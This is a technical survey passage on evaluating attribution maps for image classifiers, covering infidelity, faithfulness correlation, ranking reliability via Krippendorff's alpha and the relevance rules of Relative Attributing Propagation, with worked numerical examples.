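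They report these correlations for tables of data, not for images, but the results show how much the two choices matter. One network made predictions from medical records. With sets of 20 inputs and zero as the replacement, the gradient had the lowest correlation of six methods, 0.28, and Integrated Gradients had the highest, 0.68. When the training average replaced zero, the gradient came first with 0.63 and Integrated Gradients fell to 0.51. The set size mattered too. With zero as the replacement, DeepLIFT scored 0.84 for sets of 10 and 0.43 for sets of 20. (The paper mentions only seventeen measurements per patient, so either some of them supplied several inputs or the larger set size is a mistake.)

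### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use squared error instead of correlation and allow any kind of change to the pixels. If $I_i$ is the amount subtracted from pixel $i$, the infidelity of a map is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(R)=\mathbb E_I\left[\Big(\sum_i I_iR_i-\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\Big)^2\right],$$

where $\mathbb E_I$ is the average over the chosen perturbations. Lower is better. The scores here are effects per unit of change, as with a gradient. For maps such as input times gradient, which already include the pixel's value, the experimenter adds up the scores of the removed pixels instead.

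Squared error has the practical advantage that the best map has a formula. Yeh and colleagues write it as a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, but it simplifies to

$$R^*=\big(\mathbb E[II^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb E\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big],$$

provided that the inverse exists. This is ordinary least-squares regression. The map with the least infidelity is the linear model that best fits the network's responses to the perturbations, so it depends on which perturbations the experimenter chose.

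### A network with two inputs

Suppose a max-pooling unit outputs the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. Removing either input alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1, but removing both lowers the output by 1.

If the experimenter tests only single removals, the best map is (0, 0), with an infidelity of zero. If all three removals count equally, the infidelity of a map $(a,b)$ is

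$$\tfrac13\big(a^2+b^2+(a+b-1)^2\big),$$

which is smallest at $a=b=\tfrac13$.

| Map | Infidelity, single removals | Infidelity, all three removals |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The equal split isn't the best map in either column, even though its scores add up to the total drop. More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the tests remove both inputs and the rest are divided equally between the single removals, the best map gives each input $2p/(1+3p)$. This score rises from 0 to 1/2 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so an experimenter can make any score in that range optimal by changing the mix of tests.

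Yeh and colleagues prove the same point for established methods. Each is the best possible map for some choice of perturbations:

| Perturbation | Map with the least infidelity | In the two-input example |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels at once, to a reference image | Any map that satisfies completeness | Any pair that adds up to 1 |
| One pixel, by a tiny amount | Gradient | None, as the gradient is undefined at a tie |
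| One pixel, to zero | Single-pixel occlusion | (0, 0) |
| Random sets, with a particular weighting | Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) |

They also computed the best map for the removal of random squares and tested it with the same kind of removal. On ImageNet its infidelity was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for Guided Backprop, 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 0.25 for the gradient. They acknowledge that this map was bound to score best because they had optimised it for the test.

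An experiment tested whether infidelity matches what people can learn from a map. It used pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the animal and another on the caption. Sixteen people looked at maps from four methods and guessed which half each network used. They were right 88% of the time with the map that had the lowest infidelity, but only 47% to 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which is no better than chance. However, the perturbations used to produce the lowest-infidelity map removed exactly one half of the picture or the other, so the experimenters had tailored that map to the question they asked.

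Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the choice of comparisons must itself be justified, partly by the purpose of the explanation. For the two-input network, (0, 0) is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know whether damage to one pixel could change the output, but it would mislead someone who wants to know where the evidence is.

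### When effects do not add up

All three scores predict the effect of removing a set by adding up the attributions of its members. In a convolutional network, this prediction fails in at least three common situations.

The first is redundancy, as in the two-input example or a photograph in which either of a dog's ears is enough for the network to classify it. Removing one input at a time then underestimates their joint effect.

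Interaction can cause the opposite error. If the output is the smaller of the two inputs, removing either one or both lowers it by 1. The single drops add up to 2, twice the true joint drop. If all three removals count equally, the best map is (2/3, 2/3), again with an infidelity of 1/9.

Saturation means that the output has stopped responding to increases in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses it to criticise the gradient, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats the example with the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$. The output stays at 1 when the input drops from 2 to 1, then falls to 0 when the input drops from 1 to 0, so no single score per unit of change can fit both steps. If two pixels feed the same unit, as in $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ with both equal to 1, removing the first pixel, the second, or both has the same effects as in the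 max-pooling example.

Softmax also saturates, so effects that add up in the logit may not add up in the probability. When the class in the four-region example competes with one other class, removing the region that contributes 3 lowers the probability by 0.612 if the region that contributes 4 is already gone, but by only 0.045 if that region is still there. This is a good reason to compute these scores from logits.

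When the effects of inputs aren't additive, even the best map usually has some infidelity. In the two-input example, the equal split's infidelity of 1/6 consists of 1/9 that no map can avoid and 1/18 that comes from the map itself. The unavoidable part is the same for every map of the same image under the same perturbations, so it affects comparisons between networks but not between methods. A network with stronger interactions will have higher infidelities even if its maps are as good as possible.

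### Patches and rescaling

Removing scattered pixels from a photograph loses little information, so Yeh and colleagues removed squares instead, with sides of 1 to 10 pixels on MNIST and 10 to 30 on ImageNet. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) also uses square patches, both for infidelity and for faithfulness correlation, which by default draws single pixels at random.

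Patches make the perturbations more meaningful but test less of the map. If the two inputs of the max-pooling example always disappear together, (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) and even (5, −4) all get a perfect infidelity score. The redundancy no longer causes an error because the test no longer measures how the map divides the credit between the two inputs. Overlapping squares of several sizes, like those of Yeh and colleagues, recover some of this detail. In-domain single deletion also uses patches, but it compares only ranks.

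Both papers also rescale each map before computing its infidelity, a step that Yeh and colleagues already used in 2019. Without it, the result would depend on each map's units. If $q$ is the drop a map predicts and $\Delta$ is the drop that occurs, the best factor is

$$c=\frac{\mathbb E[q\Delta]}{\mathbb E[q^2]}.$$

In the two-input example with all three removals, $c$ is 2/3 for the equal split. Rescaling turns the split into (1/3, 1/3), so both maps have an infidelity of 1/9. Rescaled infidelity therefore tests the ratios between scores, not their absolute size. The factor can also be negative, so unless the experimenter rules that out, a map with every sign reversed gets the same rescaled infidelity as the original.

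Satkiewicz and colleagues used these versions to test their own method, the soft pullback, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An ordinary gradient passes through a max-pooling unit only to the largest input, while the soft pullback also passes some of it to inputs that are nearly as large. On a ResNet-50, replacing the gradient with the soft pullback lowered infidelity from 83.3 to 6.0 and raised faithfulness correlation from 0.24 to 0.39. Inside SmoothGrad, the same replacement lowered infidelity from 66.9 to 8.1 but left faithfulness correlation at about 0.33.

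One possible reason is that a map can improve its infidelity score by getting the average drop right, whereas correlation doesn't depend on the average. Suppose removing three patches lowers the output by 9, 10 and 11, and a map predicts 11, 10 and 9. Its infidelity is 2.7, far better than the 100.7 of an all-zero map, yet its correlation is −1. The two tests also used different replacements, random values for infidelity and grey for correlation, so this may not be the whole explanation.

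Satkiewicz and colleagues also took absolute values of the attributions before computing the correlation, which puts signed maps at a disadvantage. In the four-region example, the correct map becomes 4, 3, 1, 2, and its correlation for single regions falls from 1 to 0.68, below the 0.76 of the map 10, 2, 1, 0. Satkiewicz and colleagues accept that any choice of perturbations biases the result and present their scores as faithfulness under one protocol.

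## How far the scores agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked whether the scores that researchers use to judge attribution maps give consistent results. Psychologists check personality tests the same way, because they can't compare the results with a person's true personality. Consistency doesn't make a score right, but nobody should rely on a score that changes when the same measurement is repeated.

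### Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose a removal test ranks three attribution methods, A, B and C, separately on each image. If every image puts A first, A will probably do best on the next image too. Krippendorff's alpha measures this kind of agreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the rankings are the same for all images, about 0 when they are random, and negative when they disagree more than expected by chance.

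For rankings without ties, the calculation uses squared differences in rank. Suppose two images rank the methods A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. Method A then has the ranks 1, 1 and 2. The squared differences between pairs of images are 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3. Method B also has an average of 2/3, and method C has 0, so $D_o$ is 4/9. Pooling all nine ranks and averaging the squared difference over every possible pair gives a $D_e$ of 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − (4/9)/1.5 = 0.70. It falls quickly if the last image disagrees more:

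| Order on the last image | Alpha |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 |
| B, A, C | 0.70 |
| C, A, B | 0.11 |
| C, B, A | −0.19 |

With many images and no ties, alpha is almost exactly the average rank correlation between pairs of images. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often consider alpha values below 0.65 unreliable.

### Reliability on CIFAR-10

Tomsett and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, where it reached 86% accuracy. They used all 10,000 test images to compare the absolute gradient, input times gradient, DeepSHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that gives only positive scores). They used a Sobel edge filter as a control.

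They computed AOPC under MoRF and LeRF, removing up to 100 single pixels, about a tenth of the image. They also altered 100 randomly chosen pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's attribution with the resulting drop in probability. The replacement was either the mean colour or random colours. These are the alphas without the edge filter:

| Score | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
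| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Including the edge filter raised the highest alpha from 0.37 to 0.48, because the filter ranked low under MoRF on most images. Alpha therefore depends on which methods the experimenter compares, and adding an obviously bad one can raise it.

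A low alpha doesn't make an average over many images unreliable. If the rankings from two images correlate at 0.13 on average, the average ranks from two separate random samples of 100 images should correlate at about

$$\frac{100\times0.13}{1+99\times0.13}=0.94.$$

Consistent with this, the confidence intervals around the average AOPCs were very narrow. The low alphas matter more to someone interpreting a single map, such as a doctor looking at one patient's scan, because the method with the best average score may not have produced the best map for that patient.

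The average rankings had a different problem, because MoRF and LeRF put the methods in opposite orders. Input times gradient and DeepSHAP did best under MoRF, while deep Taylor decomposition and the edge filter did best under LeRF, even though the edge filter doesn't use the network. Tomsett and colleagues point out that deep Taylor decomposition and the edge filter both give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and that replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information.

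Signed scores also contributed, because LeRF first removes the pixels that input times gradient and DeepSHAP score as evidence against the class. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing this evidence could hardly raise the probability. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods did better than a random order under LeRF.

Finally, Tomsett and colleagues tested whether the images a method explained well by one score were also the ones it explained well by another. Across the four attribution methods, MoRF with the mean colour and MoRF with random colours correlated at 0.58 to 0.77. The single-pixel score correlated with MoRF at only 0.00 to 0.34, and with LeRF at −0.22 to −0.09. MoRF and LeRF correlated at 0.16 to 0.77. They conclude that the scores do not generally measure the same thing.

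A high AOPC is good under MoRF but bad under LeRF, so if these correlations use the raw scores, a negative value means the two tests agree. The small negative values then show weak agreement, while the 0.77 between MoRF and LeRF for DeepSHAP shows strong disagreement. One likely reason is that the class score of some images drops easily whichever pixels the experimenter removes, which raises both AOPCs.

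These results come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them to illustrate that such scores can be unreliable, not to prove that they always are.

### Training the network to make rankings steadier

In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) suspected that the rankings were unsteady because networks behave erratically on altered images. They trained ResNet-50s on photographs of birds, cars and aircraft, on images of the bowel and on microscope images of human embryos. They then computed alpha for 12 attribution methods and 8 scores, using 100 to 200 images per dataset.

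They tried three changes to the training, separately and in combination. One added images with parts masked or blurred, much as the scores would alter them. Another added adversarial images. The last replaced the usual training loss, $-\log p$, with the focal loss

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\gamma=2$, for example, the focal loss is a quarter of the usual loss at $p=0.5$ but only a hundredth of it at $p=0.9$. The network then gains little from becoming more confident about easy images.

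Averaged over the datasets and scores, masked images raised alpha by 0.06 and the focal loss raised it by 0.03, while adversarial images lowered it by 0.01. All three together raised it by 0.08. Individual results differed widely from these averages. With masked images and the focal loss, alpha on the car photographs rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for a score that darkens the regions a map marks as important, but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for a score that darkens the unimportant regions.

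Gomez and Mouchère report that all the changes from this combination were statistically significant, but their test made that almost inevitable. They resampled the images 5,000 times for each network and tested whether the two sets of 5,000 alphas differed. Drawing more resamples can make even a tiny difference significant without adding any new images.

They also estimated what share of the images a researcher needs to find the same top-ranked method with 95% probability. For Grad-CAM and three related methods, masked images and the focal loss lowered the share from 47% to 29%. Combining all three changes raised alpha the most, but it increased the share to 53% for this group and from 26% to 37% for a group of gradient-based methods.

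On the bird photographs, training with masked images and the focal loss raised accuracy on masked images from 44.1% to 58.1%, but lowered accuracy on intact ones from 76.6% to 73.9%. The resulting ranking of methods applies to the newly trained network and may not hold for a network already in use.

Rankings can be steadier when the test doesn't remove pixels. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, adapted two of the tests that Tomsett and colleagues used. They combined four photographs into a mosaic, two from the class being explained and two from other classes, and measured how much of a map's positive score fell on the first two. On ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all ImageNet classes. On VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, it stayed below 0.6.

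Fresz and colleagues found that different scores computed from the same mosaics usually ranked the methods differently. They also point out that a map could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel in the correct photograph. A method that always did this would be useless, but the score would be perfectly consistent because it would rank that method first on every mosaic.

### Rankings across networks and datasets

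A method that beats another on one network may not do so on a different one. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight methods in 26 settings, which were 13 pairs of network and dataset, each tested with both MoRF and LeRF. They used six convolutional networks, including ResNets, VGG-19 and Inception-v4, and four datasets containing satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet photographs.

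Two rankings counted as strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8. When only the network changed, 2 of 18 pairs of rankings were strongly correlated, and when only the dataset changed, 5 of 18 were. None of the nine comparisons between MoRF and LeRF met this threshold. Agreement was rare even allowing for how strict the threshold is (with eight methods, a single one dropping four places lowers the correlation to 0.76). ROAD did no better in the four settings where Duan and colleagues tried it.

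The rankings for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images were almost the same after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. Scores that were mostly noise would not repeat so well, so the differences between networks probably reflect something real about the networks or about how they respond to altered images.

Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into one score per method, called Meta-Rank. If $P_{pq}$ is the share of settings in which method $p$ beats method $q$, the scores $\kappa$ should satisfy

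$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\log\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}.$$

Winning 20 of 26 settings, for example, corresponds to a difference of log(20/6) = 1.2. Eight methods give 28 such equations, which generally have no exact common solution, so the final scores satisfy them only approximately. The formula needs an extra rule when one method wins every time, because the log ratio is then infinite.

Input times gradient came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. The gradient, LRP and Guided Backprop scored slightly below zero, and deconvolution came last with −3.97. The top two methods differ by only 0.25, which corresponds to winning 56% of the settings, or 14 to 15 out of 26.

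A ranking from 26 settings is harder to manipulate than a ranking from one, but combining settings can cancel out only the biases that differ between them. All 26 settings remove individual pixels, so the ranking still depends on that choice. When Blücher and colleagues removed larger regions and combined MoRF with LeRF, input times gradient came last of six and LRP did much better.

*EvalAttAI* (2023) compared ordinary networks with robust ones, which are designed to withstand noise and adversarial changes, on natural and medical images. The deletion and insertion tests gave contradictory results. By the paper's own score, robust networks were not generally easier to explain, although their maps looked more plausible. The exception was the plain gradient applied to a type of Bayesian network, which estimates the uncertainty in its predictions.

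### Thirty rock grains

Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026), in *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, show how little a small removal test can establish. They studied a vision transformer that identifies mineral grains in thin slices of rock. It receives two microscope images of each grain, one in plane-polarised light and one in cross-polarised light, and processes them in separate branches. The same statistical problem applies to convolutional networks.

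The test used 30 correctly classified grains from 29 slices. For each branch, the experimenters divided the image into small regions and replaced them with the image's mean colour, in the order ranked by each of five attribution methods. They compared each result with the average result from three random orders. The score was the area above the probability curve, as a fraction of the original probability, so a higher score was better.

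Four of the ten differences from random order had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero:

| Method and branch | Difference from random | 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, cross-polarised | 0.048 | 0.006 to 0.092 | −0.021 to 0.117 |
| Chefer branch adaptation, cross-polarised | 0.057 | 0.002 to 0.119 | −0.035 to 0.150 |
| Chefer cross adaptation, plane-polarised | −0.043 | −0.078 to −0.011 | −0.097 to 0.011 |
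| Attention rollout, plane-polarised | −0.031 | −0.061 to −0.003 | −0.078 to 0.015 |

The two Chefer adaptations combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients, while attention rollout uses the attention weights alone. Wood and colleagues made 41 comparisons in total, including comparisons between methods and between branches. Even if no real differences existed, about two of 41 ordinary 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. Simultaneous intervals allow for this by being wide enough that all 41 should contain the true values about 95% of the time. All 41 included zero, so the test established no ranking.

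It also did not show that the methods were no better than random. Random order scored 0.183 on the cross-polarised branch, and Grad-CAM's simultaneous interval includes improvements of up to 0.117, which would be large. If Grad-CAM's average advantage and its variation between slices stayed the same, about 60 slices would be enough for the interval to exclude zero. Distinguishing Grad-CAM from the Chefer branch adaptation, which scored only 0.009 higher, would probably take many more slices.

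The averages also hide large differences between grains. On the cross-polarised branch, Grad-CAM beat random order on 20 grains and lost on 10, with differences from −0.158 to 0.398. Showing only a few of the best grains could make Grad-CAM look far more successful than it was.

### Tuning to the metric

Researchers can also get a high score by designing a method around the test. Schinagl and colleagues did this openly when they trained their map-making network on deletion and insertion scores. If such a method beats other methods on new images, it has learned a pixel ordering that changes the output quickly when pixels are replaced as they are in the test. This is useful for anyone who wants that ordering, but it may work by disrupting the classifier. Beating other methods on a different kind of test, which played no part in the training, would be better evidence of faithfulness.

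Researchers can tune an attribution method without any training by trying several versions and keeping the one that ranks best on pixel flipping and localisation. If ten versions are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score will be about 0.03 too high on average. Testing the chosen version on new images removes this advantage, but the version may still suit the particular pixel replacement or step size used in pixel flipping. Choosing by localisation also favours versions that highlight the object, even when the network relies on the background.

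More scores help only if they differ enough. Insertion and LeRF, for example, can use the same altered images, so a method tuned to one may do well on the other for the same reason. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several scores and looking for ways to make each one give misleading results, as the edge filter did with LeRF.

### Faulty scores or different claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement arises because the scores test different claims, not because the scores are faulty. People who agree that an explanation should describe the network's behaviour accurately can still disagree about what the explanation claims. Highlighted pixels could mean that the output depends on those pixels, or that those pixels alone are enough to produce it. If the network can recognise a dog from either ear alone, a map that highlights one ear is correct under the second reading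 but not the first, because the network could still use the other ear.

For this reason, they call faithfulness "incompletely specified". To turn it into a score, someone has to choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses count in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues write eight existing scores in this form, including these four:

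| Score | Altered inputs | What counts in the map's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC under MoRF | Top-ranked pixels removed | A large drop in output | Average |
| Insertion | Only top-ranked pixels restored | A high output | Average |
| Infidelity | Pixels changed in a chosen way | A small squared error in the predicted drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of pixels replaced | Summed attributions that rise with the drop | Correlation |

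On this view, the right score depends on how people will use the explanation, so it is a mistake to ask which score is correct in general. The main example is the notice that American lenders must send to state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments separately raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5.

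Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the two factors. A notice limited to two reasons would therefore list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The Shapley ranking is therefore a reasonable way to divide responsibility for the score but a poor guide to which error is most worth correcting. If the lender had recorded the credit use incorrectly, for example, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

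This argument explains some of the disagreement between MoRF and LeRF, which test different claims when pieces of evidence interact. It is a less convincing explanation of why the edge filter does well under LeRF. Tomsett and colleagues attribute that result partly to the fact that replacing pixels with the mean colour changes flat areas very little. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim or part of how it is measured.

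The argument also doesn't explain low alphas, since alpha compares rankings from the same score on different images. Those rankings may differ because the score is noisy or because different methods work best on different images. Tomsett and colleagues did not check whether a score repeats on the same image, reasoning that the attribution methods and the network are deterministic. But random replacement colours change between runs. Repeating the test on the same images with new colours would show how much of the disagreement comes from the random colours.

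## How Relative Attributing Propagation scores units

Nam and colleagues developed RAP because LRP often gives positive and negative relevance to the same part of an image. They made two relevance maps for a photograph of a dog, one by passing relevance back only through positive contributions and the other only through negative ones. Both maps marked the same areas of the dog. When LRP-α2β1 combines the two, much of the relevance cancels, leaving a mixture of small positive and negative spots that looks purple in the usual red and blue color scheme. They report similar problems with the epsilon rule, Integrated Gradients and pattern attribution, a method that estimates which part of each layer's input carries the signal.

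Strongly active units cause the overlap. LRP distributes relevance in proportion to each unit's contribution, which grows with its activation. A highly active unit therefore gets a large share of the positive relevance from every unit it excites and of the negative relevance from every unit it inhibits.

Suppose three lower units have activations of 6, 2 and 6, all weights are 1 or −1, and there are no biases. Upper unit A receives the contributions 6, 2 and −6, and upper unit B receives −6, 2 and 6, so both have an activation of 2. If the logit is 2A + 3B, it equals 10, and A and B have relevances of 4 and 6. Under LRP-α2β1, the first lower unit receives 2 × 6/8 × 4 = 6 from A and −6 from B, which cancel to zero. The second and third units each receive 5, although the second unit's activation is only a third as large as those of the other two.

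Nam and colleagues use a similar example without numbers. They argue that the first unit's relevance should be high because it strongly affects the next layer's activations. RAP therefore scores units by the size of their influence relative to other units, mostly regardless of whether that influence is positive or negative.

### The last layer

RAP starts from the logit of the predicted class, $R_j$, and shares it out among the units of the penultimate layer. Each unit receives its own contribution, scaled up or down to account for the bias $b_j$:

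$$R_i=z_{ij}\,\frac{R_j+b_j}{R_j}.$$

The published formula has the sum of all contributions in place of $z_{ij}$, which would give every unit the same relevance and make it impossible to rank them. The surrounding text describes relevance that follows each unit's actual contribution, so the version above must be close to what Nam and colleagues meant.

Even in this form, the formula does not quite conserve relevance if $R_j$ is the logit. Suppose the contributions are 5, −3 and 2 and the bias is 1, so the logit is 5. The factor is then 6/5, and the three relevances add up to 4.8. In general, the total differs from the logit by $b_j^2/R_j$. If $R_j$ in the fraction instead means the sum of the contributions before the bias, the factor is 5/4 and the total is exactly 5. The choice does not change the ranking, because each factor applies equally to every unit. The archived code, *wjNam/Relative_Attributing_Propagation*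 (2020), is the place to check which form was implemented.

RAP then removes the signs:

$$R'_i=|R_i|\,\frac{\sum_{i'}R_{i'}}{\sum_{i'}|R_{i'}|}.$$

Without a bias, the contributions 5, −3 and 2 add up to 4, and their absolute values add up to 10. RAP multiplies each absolute value by 4/10 and gets 2, 1.2 and 0.8. The total is still 4, but the second unit, which lowered the logit, has more relevance than the third, which raised it. LRP-α1β0 gives 2.9, 0 and 1.1.

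Nam and colleagues apply this normalisation only once, at the penultimate layer. A contribution's sign has its clearest meaning there, because these units feed directly into the logit and a negative contribution counts against the class. Without the signs, RAP treats the second unit as important and passes positive relevance to whatever activated it, so the lower layers receive no information about which units raised or lowered the logit.

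The normalisation also requires a positive total. If someone used RAP to explain a class with a negative logit, every unit in the penultimate layer would get negative relevance, and the most influential unit would get the lowest score. This rarely matters for the predicted class, because its logit is the highest and so is rarely negative.

### A step through the middle layers

In the layers below, RAP passes relevance down through positive and negative contributions separately. Each upper unit sends its full relevance $R_j$ to the units that contributed positively to it. It also sends an extra amount, $\nu_j$, to the units that contributed negatively:

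$$\nu_j=R_j\,\frac{\sum_i|z_{ij}^-|}{\sum_i\big(|z_{ij}^+|+|z_{ij}^-|\big)},\qquad
\bar R_i=\sum_j\left(\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j+\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^-}\,\nu_j\right).$$

Both fractions in the second formula are positive, since a negative number divided by a negative sum is positive. A lower unit therefore gets positive relevance from an important unit above it, whether it excited or inhibited the upper unit.

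The extra amounts make the total too large. To restore conservation, RAP subtracts the same number from every active unit in the lower layer. If $\Gamma$ units are active, then for each of them

$$R_i=\bar R_i-\frac1\Gamma\sum_j\nu_j.$$

Nam and colleagues call this uniform shifting. Inactive units keep a relevance of zero.

For example, an upper unit with a relevance of 10 might receive the contributions 6, 1.8, 0.2 and −4 from four units. The positive contributions add up to 8, so the three units that made them get 7.5, 2.25 and 0.25. The negative contribution makes up 4/12 of the absolute total, so $\nu_j$ is 10 × 4/12 = 3.33, which goes to the fourth unit. The four scores add up to 13.33, so RAP spreads the excess of 3.33 evenly over the four active units, subtracting 0.83 from each.

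| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −4 | 4 |
| RAP before the shift | 7.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 3.33 | 13.33 |
| RAP after the shift | 6.67 | 1.42 | −0.58 | 2.5 | 10 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −10 | 10 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 10 |

RAP gives the same scores as LRP-α1β0, except that it adds 3.33 to the unit that contributed negatively and subtracts 0.83 from every unit. If an upper unit has no negative contributions, $\nu_j$ is zero and RAP passes that unit's relevance down exactly as LRP-α1β0 does.

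The absolute values in the formula for $\nu_j$ keep the extra relevance small. If the fourth contribution were −7.9 instead of −4, the contributions would sum to 0.1. Using that sum as the denominator would give a $\nu_j$ of 790, while using the sum of the absolute values gives 4.97. Nam and colleagues say that relevance degenerated when they computed the ratio with the original signs. In a ReLU network without biases, an active unit's positive contributions always outweigh its negative ones, so $\nu_j$ can't exceed half of $R_j$.

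Biases can break conservation here, as in LRP. A large positive bias can activate an upper unit whose contributions are all negative. No unit can then receive the relevance meant for positive contributors, and the shift subtracts as much relevance as the negative contributors received, so the upper unit's relevance disappears from the total.

### What a negative score means

Under LRP-α2β1, the unit that contributed −4 has a relevance of −10, which marks it as evidence against whatever the upper unit detects. Under RAP, it gets 2.5, more than the 1.42 given to the unit that contributed 1.8. RAP gives a negative score only to the unit that contributed 0.2. Removing that unit would lower the upper unit's activation from 4 to 3.8, whereas removing the unit that contributed −4 would raise it to 8.

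Negative relevance in RAP means little influence, not evidence against the class. Nam and colleagues describe RAP's scale as running from highly relevant to highly irrelevant, but they draw their maps in the same red and blue as other methods, which makes the maps easy to misread. A blue patch of water in a RAP map of a ship does not mean that the water lowered the logit for "ship". If something in the picture did lower that logit, RAP may well colour it red.

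Some uses of attribution maps depend on the sign of the scores. On MNIST, flipping the most negative pixels in LRP's maps turned threes into eights because those pixels were evidence against an eight. The most negative pixels in a RAP map should be among the least important, so flipping them would not remove the evidence against an eight.

Nam and colleagues write that what separates important units from unimportant ones is the amount of a contribution, not its direction. The formulas only partly achieve this. Before the shift, each unit of positive contribution in the example earns 10/8 = 1.25 of relevance, but each unit of negative contribution earns only 10/12 = 0.83. In general, a negative contribution earns a fraction

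$$\frac{\sum_i z_{ij}^+}{\sum_i\big(z_{ij}^++|z_{ij}^-|\big)}$$

of what a positive contribution of the same size earns, which is two thirds here. With the contributions 5, 3 and −4, for example, the scores before the shift are 6.25, 3.75 and 3.33, so the unit that contributed 3 ranks above the one that contributed −4. At the penultimate layer, by contrast, RAP treats the two directions equally.

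Scores become harder to interpret after several layers. Suppose the unit with a score of −0.58 received contributions of 3 and −1 from the layer below. Before that layer's shift, the unit that contributed 3 gets −0.58 and the one that contributed −1 gets −0.15. The unit with more influence now has the lower score because it influenced an unimportant unit, as Nam and colleagues intend. A negative score deep in the network can therefore mean that a unit had little influence, or that it had a lot of influence on units that mattered little.

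### When cancelling is the right answer

RAP solves the problem in the three-unit example from the start of this section by giving high relevance to the first and third units, which have the highest activations. Whether those scores are right depends on what someone wants to know. With only three units, we can remove each one in turn and recalculate the logit, which was originally 10.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
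|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| RAP | 4.14 | 1.07 | 4.79 |
| Logit after removal | 24 | 0 | 16 |

Removing the second unit makes the remaining contributions to each upper unit cancel, so the logit falls to zero. Removing either of the other units raises the logit, because it eliminates a contribution of −6 to one upper unit. RAP ranks the second unit last, even though it is the only one whose removal lowers the logit. LRP-α2β1 does somewhat better, ranking it joint first.

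This example is deliberately extreme, since large contributions almost cancel in both upper units, but it shows that cancellation in LRP is not always a fault. The first unit activates A and suppresses B, and its overall effect on the logit differs from its effect on A alone. A method that adds up the sizes of these effects can't detect when they offset each other.

RAP's approach makes more sense for finding which units were heavily involved in the computation, regardless of direction. Size may also matter more than sign after large changes to an image, as Hesse and colleagues suggested.

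### What the uniform shift assumes

The shift decides which units get negative scores, so its size matters. In the four-unit step, the shift is 3.33 divided by the number of active units in the layer. An upper unit in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small window, but RAP spreads the excess over the whole layer. Suppose the lower layer also has active units that contribute nothing to this upper unit and receive no relevance from any other:

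| Active units in the layer | Shift | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Each other unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 6.67 | 1.42 | −0.58 | 2.50 | none |
| 10 | 0.33 | 7.17 | 1.92 | −0.08 | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 7.33 | 2.08 | 0.08 | 3.17 | −0.17 |

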